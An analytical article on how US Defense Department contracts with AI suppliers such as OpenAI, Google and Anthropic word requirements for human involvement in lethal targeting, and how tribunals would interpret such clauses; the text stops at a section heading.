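# Writing enforceable human-involvement clauses for military AI contracts

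## What is a human-involvement clause, and whom does it bind?

A human-involvement clause is contract language that requires a person to take part in a decision to use lethal force when the military uses an AI system. In the United States, such clauses appear in agreements between the Department of Defense and the companies that supply its AI models. According to press reports summarised by Fudan University, Google's April 2026 agreement includes a clause stating that Google's models should not be used in autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human supervision and control.

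Contracts matter because few other rules limit military AI. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a system of "regulation by contract", in which limits come increasingly from deals with individual companies and less from statutes. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, which lets the government use a system for any purpose the law permits. The issue became public in February, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Its competitor OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours.

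What a human-involvement clause achieves depends on which person must do what, and at which point in an attack.

### The steps of an attack

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The account below follows the Department of Defense's joint manual on targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), which the department has since revised. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that a version approved in April 2026 allows more use of AI in designating targets. The table uses plainer names and splits the "target" step in two, because selecting a target and approving an attack on it are different acts.

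| Step | What happens | Where a person can act |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect something that may be a target | An analyst decides whether it deserves a closer look |
| Identify (fix, track) | Staff establish what the object is and where, and keep it in view | An analyst confirms or rejects the identification |
| Select (target) | Staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and match a weapon to it | A planner or military lawyer can take it off the list |
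| Approve (target) | Someone with authority decides to engage | A commander or delegate agrees, refuses or changes the plan |
| Release (engage) | The order reaches the operator of the weapon, who carries it out | The operator can hold fire or abort |
| Assess | Staff judge the damage | An analyst recommends for or against another attack |

The lethal decision (the choice to attack a particular target or set of targets) belongs to the fourth row, but who makes it varies a good deal. For planned attacks, the joint force commander approves, amends or rejects a prioritised list of targets. The air component commander then passes authority to the crews who fly the missions, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains. Most such planning cycles take 72 to 96 hours. Batch approval, in which one signature covers many targets, is therefore ordinary practice and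 does not depend on AI.

Attacks on targets that turn up unexpectedly may have to be completed within minutes. For such attacks, U.S. Air Force doctrine gives the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information and a direct link to the weapon's operator. The air component commander may delegate that authority to the chief of the combat operations division, and a crew may need clearance from a controller in another aircraft or on the ground. A drone that carries both sensors and weapons can shorten the approval process further. "A human decided" may therefore refer to a general who signed a target list days before the attack or to the pilot who fired.

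Militaries have so far used AI mostly for the steps in the upper rows of the table. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both can be true because a person can still carry out the fourth step when software does nearly everything before it. That person may then know little about the target beyond what the software shows.

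### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually describes human involvement with three labels. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches them to the Pentagon's own categories:

- Human in the loop: the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected (a "semi-autonomous" weapon).
- Human on the loop: the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, while an operator can monitor it and halt an engagement (an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon).
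- Human out of the loop: once activated, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention (full autonomy).

These descriptions are serviceable for machines but weak as contract terms, as a hypothetical strike shows. An AI model reviews drone video and flags thirty vehicles as parts of a missile battalion. An officer approves the list. Two hours later, eight armed drones leave for the area with a single operator watching all of them. Some of the vehicles have moved, but the drones find and attack them.

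The supplier and the department could both call this a human in the loop, because the officer selected the group. But the label doesn't require the officer to open any of the thirty images, or to spend more than a few seconds on the list. It also doesn't settle whether the nine o'clock approval still holds once the vehicles have scattered. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises the same problem with a tank formation that breaks up in the twenty minutes before a drone swarm arrives, and finds no clear answer in Pentagon policy.

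Suppose the contract instead required a human on the loop. The operator would have to be able to stop an attack, but would not have to act. An operator who never touched the controls during the flight would have complied, and so would one who had to follow eight attacks at once but could follow only two.

A strike with no operator is out of the loop, but an officer still chose the area, the time and the weapon. US policy treats such choices as human involvement. It calls for a person to judge the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then act on its own (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

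A label can also change while the hardware stays the same. Anduril, a defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each engagement, which would put that person "in the loop". Just Security concludes that autonomy depends both on what a machine can do and on whether people choose to let it act. If a contract names only the label, whoever writes the operating procedure makes that choice.

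Legislators have also conflated the labels. A House bill of July 2026, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", meeting the weakest of these requirements would be enough. Another provision is much more precise. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, and an outsider could check whether they had done so.

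### Use restrictions and design requirements

Human-involvement clauses can bind the buyer or the supplier. A use restriction limits what the buyer, here the government, may do with the system, while a design requirement obliges the supplier to build the system so that people can control it.

For the strike above, a use restriction might read, "The department shall not attack a vehicle that the model has flagged unless an officer has approved that vehicle." Only the department can break this promise, and most of the evidence of a breach will be in the department's own files. A design requirement might read, "The software shall not send a target to a weapon until an authorised user has approved it." Here the supplier makes the promise, and engineers can test whether the software meets the requirement. But if the department then tells a junior officer to approve everything that appears, the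 supplier has still kept its promise and nobody is in breach.

A company may believe it has restricted the government when the clause it signed only covers how the product must be built. The best-known phrase in this field, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from a sentence about design, so a clause that copies it unchanged may not restrict what the government does.

Some suppliers add technical limits. OpenAI points to its safety stack, the refusals, filters and monitoring it runs around its model. Tillipman considers this perhaps the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's deal, since software can stop a forbidden use as it happens. She also notes that it is unclear which prevails if the safety stack blocks something that "any lawful use" permits.

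### Three routes to the military user

The same sentence can have different force depending on the kind of agreement that contains it.

A standard procurement contract falls under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying goods and services. The regulation supplies default clauses and a default process for resolving disputes. Unlike a private customer, the government can also direct changes to the work and end the contract for its own convenience.

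An Other Transaction agreement falls outside that rulebook. The parties write their own terms, including any on disputes, and no default rules supply what they leave out. Anthropic's direct deal of July 2025 was a two-year prototype agreement of this type, with a ceiling of $200 million. Tillipman reads the press coverage as suggesting that many of the recent AI deals are also Other Transaction agreements. OpenAI has not said what type of agreement it signed and uses "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably, so outsiders cannot tell which default rules, if any, supplement its terms.

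On the third route, the developer sells to an integrator, a company that builds the model into a larger system and sells that system to the military. A use restriction in the developer's contract binds the integrator, but it binds the government only if the government has made a matching promise in its own contract with the integrator.

This route is heavily used. Claude runs on classified networks through Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies. The US military uses Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude generated proposed targets in Maven for the campaign in Iran. If so, the use of Claude closest to a lethal decision took place under a chain of contracts, and Anthropic's direct agreement with the department may not have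 set the terms. An integrator can also use several models at once, which, as Fudan University observes, weakens any one company's power to enforce its conditions.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Drafters on both sides repeatedly refer to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It is internal policy that binds the military services, the commands and the other parts of the department. A supplier takes on duties under it only through a contract. This account covers the January 2023 version, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026.

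Its central rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The glossary deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level varies with the circumstances. A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, break off or seek further input from the operator. Its interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

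Those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons also have duties. They must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Commanders must use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing, its approval and its operators' training.

A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, identify and prioritise targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

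Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The third seat goes to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first round and to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

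- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, if they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel only;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

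In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, though not the underlying design rule.

Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a whole group of targets once an operator has selected the group. An autonomous weapon that has passed review may select its own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A clause that requires compliance with the directive therefore does not, by itself, require a person to decide on each strike.

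The directive also has a gap that matters for companies selling language models. It covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. At the time of the Anthropic dispute, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the department was using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon (*Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The reported uses were in planning and target recommendation, and software that gives an officer a ranked list probably falls outside the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a proposal by House members to fill this gap with Pentagon guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force.

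### Three tests for a clause

To enforce the clause, the supplier must be able to prove a breach. In the imaginary strike, it would need to know who approved the thirty vehicles as targets, when, and what was on the screen. If the department never recorded these facts, or keeps them in classified files that the supplier cannot see, the clause fails however strict its wording.

To decide whether a clause was breached, a court or board has to compare what happened with a standard. A board is an administrative tribunal for government contract disputes, chiefly the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals. "An officer shall approve each vehicle" supplies a standard, but "appropriate human judgment" may not, unless something else in the contract fixes its meaning.

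An officer who clicks "approve" for thirty vehicles in a minute has met the duty in form only. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group ARI argues that supervision tends to end up this way because short decision times and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output, turn nominal oversight into "rubber-stamping".

The tests conflict. A duty to press a button before every release is easy to prove and easy for a board to apply, but an officer can meet it every time without paying attention. That officer would breach a duty to weigh each target conscientiously, but a supplier would have great trouble proving it.

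## What do the clauses written so far require?

None of the human-involvement clauses made public in the United States requires a person to approve each target. OpenAI has published a few sentences of its contract with the Department of Defense. Google's wording and the Pentagon's offer to Anthropic are known only from press reports and the accounts of people with a stake in the dispute. Each text relies on the word "appropriate" or on existing law and policy, so the department can decide much of what it has promised.

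### How the wording became a public dispute

In July 2025 the department signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept obtained the contract files through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and describes them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that could "enhance military decision making" and to refine their models in areas including "autonomous systems".

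Anthropic's agreement also restricted the department, though nobody has published its text. The blogger thezvi, drawing on public and private sources, writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that it prohibited mass domestic surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain" (the steps that lead to an attack). But Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025, recalled 25 pages of prohibitions in Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic Deal Culture Clash* (2026), including one on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. In a later podcast interview, transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), he added battlefield management and missile defence to the list.

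Michael led the negotiations for the department, so his account is partisan, but it may be compatible with Anthropic's. In a February statement reproduced in *Anthropic and the DoW*, the company defended only two exceptions and wrote that, to its knowledge, neither had held up the military's use of its models. According to thezvi, Anthropic was by then willing to loosen some of its other restrictions.

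Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo of January 2026, whose 180-day period ran until early July, meant that suppliers could no longer expect the department to accept limits stricter than the law. Its effect on existing policy is less clear. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo appears to remove the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that probably goes too far. The requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which a July letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth (Warren 2026) still treated as current policy, asking whether he planned to modify it.

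Michael tested Anthropic's terms with scenarios. He says the company granted an exception for a drone swarm descending on a sleeping base, but when he described hypersonic missiles and 90 seconds to respond, it told him to call each time he needed an exception. In Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, an Anthropic spokesman called that story "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract language allowed missile defence. Whoever is right about the conversation, Michael's broader complaint is a real drafting problem, because he could not list in advance every exception that a department of three million people might need.

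Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported on 27 February, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, that Anthropic kept its limits both in the contract and in safeguards built into Claude, and that the Pentagon wanted them removed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, emails that emerged in court four months later show that Amodei insisted on his two bans while the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". The deadline passed without a deal, Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, and OpenAI signed that evening after about two days of negotiation.

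thezvi thinks the two sides had probably found acceptable language on weapons before the talks broke down over the analysis of bulk data about Americans. The journalist Ross Andersen, quoted in thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, also reported that bulk data was the breaking point. If they are right, the department might have accepted a firmer weapons clause than any it is known to have signed.

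On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. It disclosed little about the terms beyond "lawful operational use". Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether they were identical and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February.

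The General Services Administration, which buys mainly for civilian agencies, drafted a clause in March 2026 that would let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. The draft binds a supplier only once it becomes part of a contract.

### The three known texts, side by side

The OpenAI column below comes from the company's announcement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The Google column comes from press reports. The account of the offer to Anthropic comes from Michael himself, and thezvi attributes the longest quotation in circulation to him.

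| | OpenAI (signed) | Google (signed, as reported) | Pentagon's offer to Anthropic (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody by name; by implication, the department | Nobody by name | The department |
| Verb | "will not be used" | "is not intended for, and should not be used for" | "affirms that it will ensure" |
| What is forbidden or required | No "independently" directing autonomous weapons; no taking over other high-stakes decisions | No use in autonomous weapons that lack human supervision and control | Human oversight, monitoring, and a way to override or disable the system |
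| Condition | Only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control or approval | The supervision and control must be "appropriate" | Oversight must be "appropriate"; some or all of the rest applies "as appropriate" |
| Who judges | Not stated in the published text | Not stated; Google has no veto | Not stated in the quoted text |

### OpenAI's "independently direct" sentence

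The published excerpt begins by permitting the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The limit on weapons that follows names no actor, but the department is the only user mentioned, so a board could fairly read the limit as the department's promise.

The word "independently" narrows that promise considerably. Suppose OpenAI's model had flagged the thirty vehicles in that strike and the drones' own software had guided the attack. The department could argue that the model directed nothing independently, because an officer approved the list. It could also argue that the model never directed a weapon, because it only supplied targets. The department could make both arguments however briefly the officer had looked at the images.

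The promise also applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and it is hard to identify many such cases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that officials and commentators often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* says that, as far as its contributors know, only department policy regulates autonomous weapons, and they consider that policy too vague to constrain much.

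The central rule of Directive 3000.09 also uses "judgment" where OpenAI's contract has "control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, several states in international talks on autonomous weapons have pressed for binding language on "human judgment and control", while the United States has kept to its own flexible standard. A government lawyer could argue that a policy requiring appropriate judgment does not require control. OpenAI could reasonably answer that nobody can exercise judgment over a weapon without some control of it, but if that argument succeeded, the clause would require only what the directive already does.

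OpenAI's sentence covers "autonomous weapons", but the policy most clearly gives a person control of target selection in semi-autonomous weapons. If "autonomous weapons" has the directive's meaning, the restriction covers weapons that may choose their own targets and leaves out those for which the policy is strictest.

The second half of the sentence may be more useful. It bars the system from taking over "other high-stakes decisions" that require a person's approval under the same laws and policies. If a binding rule required a commander to approve a strike, and the department let the model approve it instead, that would look like a breach. The restriction covers planning software as well as weapons. But it depends on a rule the department can often rewrite, and a commander who approves whatever the model proposes still formally makes the decision.

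The excerpt also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, citing the directive by its 2023 date. This testing takes place before deployment, and the requirement does not call for human involvement in any particular attack.

#### What the parties and their critics make of it

OpenAI's public description of its limits is stricter than the contract language. The company lists as a red line "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", without the contract's qualifier "independently" or its exception for cases where policy permits it. In September its spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected this restriction, but the published contract sentence reflects only part of it. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the deal, he had referred instead to "human responsibility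 for the use of force". As thezvi observes, responsibility is not the same as having a human in the kill chain, because an officer can be responsible for a strike without having examined its targets.

When asked whether the deal would let the department use its models to power autonomous weapons, OpenAI said it was confident this "cannot happen". Besides the contract language, it relies on running its models only in the cloud, controlling the safety stack, and having its own security-cleared engineers work alongside the military. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself ("at the edge"), which the deal does not include. OpenAI also claims that the contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing.

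The cloud argument is sound for a drone that must choose targets after losing its data link, but weaker for a model in a data centre that selects targets and sends them to drones still in contact. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud restriction made no difference, since a model used this way would run in the cloud anyway.

The administration puts less weight on any special restriction. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official, wrote that the contract "flows from the touchstone of 'all lawful use'" and refers to existing legal authorities, along with agreed safety mechanisms. He added that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. He objected to letting a private company and its chief executive decide what the limits mean. thezvi replies that a supplier cannot give an undefined contract term whatever meaning it wants, because Anthropic could end the contract on its terms or sue, and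 a court would decide whether there had been a breach.

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whose analysis thezvi summarises, concludes that the published language amounts to "all lawful use", but cautions that the contract contains much more language than OpenAI has released. thezvi agrees with his reading of the published language, but adds that naming particular rules in the contract may give OpenAI grounds to sue if the department breaks them, which it would otherwise lack.

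Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, was blunter in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*: "I'm not confident in the language at all." His verdict calls for caution because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said OpenAI might know that its red lines are empty, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. The second explanation is plausible because Altman and Lewin describe the contract so differently. Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the system.

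#### The March additions

On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording about surveillance, but OpenAI announced no change to the weapons sentence. The new wording is still instructive for anyone drafting a human-involvement clause, because Carson critiqued it in the role of an "evil" Pentagon lawyer.

The new text bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through commercially bought data. Carson imagines a lawyer reading this text narrowly. Because the clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the lawyer gives "surveillance" that law's meaning, which covers intercepting communications but not analysing data the government has bought. He reads "tracking" and "monitoring" as ongoing activities, which excludes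 one-off searches. He also argues that "the Department understands" must be weaker than "this limitation prohibits", because otherwise the drafters would have used the plainer phrase.

Carson said that the wording, if applied in good faith, improves on current law. But the same method would work on the weapons sentence, because "autonomous weapon" has a technical meaning in a directive the contract cites. The department's lawyers could insist on that meaning while the public assumes a broader one.

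### Google's "should not"

Google's reported clause is weaker than OpenAI's in almost every respect. The phrase "is not intended for" describes the product, so a buyer who uses it for an unintended purpose has not necessarily broken a promise. "Should not be used for" is closer to a prohibition, but contracts normally use "shall not" or "will not" for duties and "should" for recommendations.

The clause has one advantage: as reported, it applies to autonomous weapons whether or not department policy already requires human control. The department therefore could not avoid the clause merely by showing that policy allowed the use. It would argue that the supervision was "appropriate", a word it has long treated as flexible. For the thirty vehicles, it could call a single approval two hours before the attack appropriate, and the reported wording would not rule that out.

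Two other reported terms limit what Google could do about a disagreement. Under the agreement, Google has no veto over the government's lawful operational decisions and must help adjust the model's safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI's contract language is also weak, but OpenAI at least claims full control over its safety stack as a backstop, while Google appears to have promised to help loosen its own.

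A supporter of the deal could answer that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations and that the clause records a shared expectation. Recording that expectation may have some political value, but it gives Google little basis for a claim before a board.

### The offer that Anthropic refused

Of the three texts, only the department's offer to Anthropic names the department as the party with a duty. In Michael's version, the department "affirms that it will ensure appropriate human oversight". It also commits to monitoring the AI system and keeping a way to override or disable it, "as appropriate".

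Anthropic's lawyers saw the last two words, "as appropriate", as a loophole. thezvi gives the example of the department deciding that an override would be dangerous because an enemy might seize it. The department could then conclude that no override was appropriate, and it would no longer have to keep one. The objection is persuasive, but the quotation omits some words just before "as appropriate". Those words might show that the phrase covers only when officers use the override, which would be much less troubling than letting the department choose whether to have one.

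Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic* defends such phrases as standard legal terminology. It also argues that explicit red lines are worth having even if nobody can enforce them during an operation, because breaking them creates legal exposure and political damage, but only if they are clear. Ordinary contracts do contain many flexible terms, but in this case the department would usually be the first to judge what was appropriate, using information that Anthropic might never see.

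The department reportedly agreed late in the talks to drop most uses of "as appropriate", but that would not have fixed the clause. The earlier phrase "appropriate human oversight" has the same weakness. Even an unqualified duty to keep an override does not require anyone to approve a target, and neither does an "on the loop" clause.

Anthropic's own position had a similar gap. It objected to "fully autonomous" weapons, which Human Rights Watch describes as systems that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Under that definition, even slight human involvement takes a weapon outside the ban. The contract reportedly required a human in the kill chain, but an attack has six steps, and an analyst who glanced at the first video frame would also be in the chain. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's contract specified which person had to be involved and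 at which step.

### What the contract files show

The Intercept's lawsuit had produced more than 400 pages by September 2026, many of them heavily redacted. They include a version of OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February with a section called "System Oversight". The government blacked out the whole section, which is where one might expect to find any right to inspect records or question a use. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of what rights those companies currently have, because the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks.

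The files show that OpenAI's engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. OpenAI presents its staff as an extra check on misuse, but the clause The Intercept describes assigns them to help government employees set up and use the system. They may also have the right to report what they see, though no released text establishes that right.

The safety stack has become harder to assess because of a dispute over one document. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that a version of the agreement labelled "P00003" required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". If that wording were in force, the department could argue that a model which often refused targeting requests did not meet the contract.

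OpenAI denies ever having agreed to the phrase. Evans called the document an earlier draft from the department and said the company had rejected the language. There are reasons to doubt this explanation:

- The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.
- A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of a version called "P00003" that day.
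- A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

Days later, the same lawyer said that the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no firm date. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His statement is narrower than OpenAI's denial, because it would still be true if the wording had been in force in early February and a later version had replaced it. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading, but its text is fully redacted.

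The filing may have been an innocent error, since drafts of a contract can easily share a version number. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right until the government produces the correct document. The episode also shows how hard it would be to prove a breach, because for several days the department's own representatives gave inconsistent accounts of which text it had signed.

### How the texts score

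The table applies the three tests from the previous section. The ratings cover only the known wording, so undisclosed terms could change them. Google's text is known only from press reports, and the Pentagon's offer and Anthropic's 2025 contract are known only from interviews, commentary and press coverage.

| Text | Could a supplier prove a breach? | Is there a standard to apply? | Is it hard to satisfy on paper alone? | Source of the wording |
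|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Possibly, if its safety stack and engineers can see the use | Weak: turns on "independently" and on what policy "requires" | No: one sign-off may be enough | Excerpt published by OpenAI |
| Google, April 2026 | Unlikely: no known right to see records, and no veto | Very weak: "should" and "appropriate" | No: the department can call brief supervision appropriate | Press reports only |
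| Pentagon's offer to Anthropic, February 2026 | Partly: an override exists or it does not | Fair for the override, weak for "appropriate human oversight" | No: an override that nobody uses would satisfy it | Michael's account, relayed by thezvi |
| Anthropic's contract, July 2025 | Unclear: access to records unknown | Fair: a person took part or did not | Probably not: a minor role at any step might count | Second-hand descriptions only |

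## How do courts and boards read vague terms in government contracts?

If a supplier sued the department over one of these texts, the result would depend on words such as "appropriate", "should" and "independently". US tribunals interpret such words in a fairly settled order, starting with their ordinary meaning within the whole contract. They may also hear evidence of how people in the trade use them. If two reasonable readings remain, tribunals usually choose the one less favorable to the party that drafted the text. But the other party loses that benefit if it noticed, or should have noticed, an obvious ambiguity before signing and did not ask about it.

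No reported decision appears to interpret a human-involvement clause, so this section relies on precedents about translation software, light bulbs, windows and timber. Most disputes begin before a board or the Court of Federal Claims. Appeals from both go to the Federal Circuit, which still follows the decisions of its predecessor, the Court of Claims.

### Plain meaning within the whole contract

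In the closest precedent, a small software company tried to hold the Army to limits on how it used the company's software. In August 2010 an Army contracting officer in Afghanistan paid CiyaSoft $96,800 for 20 "single user" licences for its English–Dari translation software. CiyaSoft packed its licence terms in the box with the discs. The officer had never bought software before, and he first saw the licence when lawyers questioned him in the litigation. The Army argued that the licence terms were never part of its contract, so it could not have broken them.

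Administrative Judge McNulty of the Armed Services Board rejected that argument in *CiyaSoft Corporation* (2018). The Army had agreed to buy "licenses" and could not identify any other licence the word might refer to. Federal policy is to accept the terms that commercial software vendors customarily offer, so the contracting officer should have asked what those terms were. The ruling binds the government only to terms that match what the vendor gives other customers and that comply with federal law. An AI company might argue on this basis that the government accepted its standard usage policy along with its model. That argument would be hard to make if the company had negotiated an agreement permitting "all lawful purposes".

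The board then considered each of CiyaSoft's complaints and kept close to the licence's wording. The licence allowed installation on "only one computer system" and required the Army to supply a list of activations, and McNulty found that both terms imposed clear duties. CiyaSoft also complained that people outside the brigade that ordered the software had used it. But the licence named the "US Government" as the user, and a company that wanted a narrower limit "needed to clearly say so". By the same reasoning, a supplier that wants an officer to examine every target cannot expect a board to find that duty in a general reference to oversight.

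McNulty did supply one missing term, an implied duty to take reasonable measures against indiscriminate copying. The board upheld the appeal in part, and Crowell & Moring's *Commercial License Terms May Govern Even Without Contracting Officer Knowledge* describes the outcome as a government breach. CiyaSoft had much more trouble proving the extent of the copying. It normally required online registration, which blocked a second installation, but it had removed this requirement so that the software would run on secure computers without internet access. As a result, it could confirm only four installations, although it claimed $17.9 million for an estimated 3,700 unlicensed copies. The board found no evidence for the estimate. A company that sells its model for use on a classified network similarly gives up the ability to see how customers use it.

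A party can also name a law in a contract without promising to obey it. Between 1991 and 1995, the US Forest Service awarded fourteen timber contracts to Precision Pine. In a dispute over seven of them, the company argued that a clause listing measures to protect species covered by the Endangered Species Act guaranteed the agency's compliance with the Act. Judge Prost (2010), writing for the Federal Circuit in *Precision Pine & Timber, Inc. v. United States*, disagreed. She read the reference to the Act as an explanation of where the measures came from. She held that parties must use clear and express language showing their purpose if they want to bring outside material into a contract. A clause that merely mentions Directive 3000.09 could fail this test, while "the department shall comply with Directive 3000.09" would probably pass it.

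### What the words mean in the trade

People in a trade may use a phrase in a sense that its ordinary meaning does not suggest. In *Metric Constructors v. NASA* (Federal Circuit, 1999), a contract to build a space station facility required the builder to install new light bulbs before completing the project. NASA later deleted this work and deducted $132,570 from the price, reasoning that the builder would have had to replace every bulb. The builder argued that the construction industry understood the wording to cover only broken or burnt-out bulbs.

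The board decided for NASA, but the Federal Circuit reversed. It accepted the trade evidence as proof of a second reasonable reading, found that the ambiguity was not obvious, and read the text against NASA, which had drafted it. The court also set two limits. A term is ambiguous only if both readings are reasonable, so a disagreement between the parties is not enough, according to the extract in Cohen Seglias' *Ambiguity*. A party may rely on trade usage only if it reasonably relied on that meaning when it signed.

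The CiyaSoft dispute returned to the board over the meaning of "single user", which nobody had defined. The company took it to mean one computer and one particular person. The Army's expert compared the licence to a library book, which many people can use as long as they take turns. McNulty (2022), in *CiyaSoft Corporation*, ruled that the expert's evidence, if believed, would contradict the company's reading, and so refused to decide the point without a hearing. The meaning of two fairly ordinary words was still unsettled twelve years after the sale, and an undefined term like "human oversight" would give experts far more to argue about.

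Trade usage would often favour the department, because targeting is the department's trade. It could cite the routine advance approval of target lists and its long-standing, flexible reading of "appropriate". A supplier could call former targeting officers or military lawyers to testify that nobody in the profession treats a one-minute glance at thirty targets as oversight. That testimony could be persuasive, but the supplier would also have to show that it had this standard in mind when it signed the contract.

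More exact wording reduces the need for experts. In *TEG-Paradigm Environmental* (2006), an asbestos case, the contract required cleaning until "no traces of debris or residue are visible" to an outside observer, whom it identified by role. The Federal Circuit rejected the contractor's argument that it could leave asbestos in pores and cracks. The court also consulted trade practice, but the contract had already specified the required result and who would check for it. The published human-involvement clauses don't specify a required result or who would check for it.

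### Who wrote the words, and who should have asked

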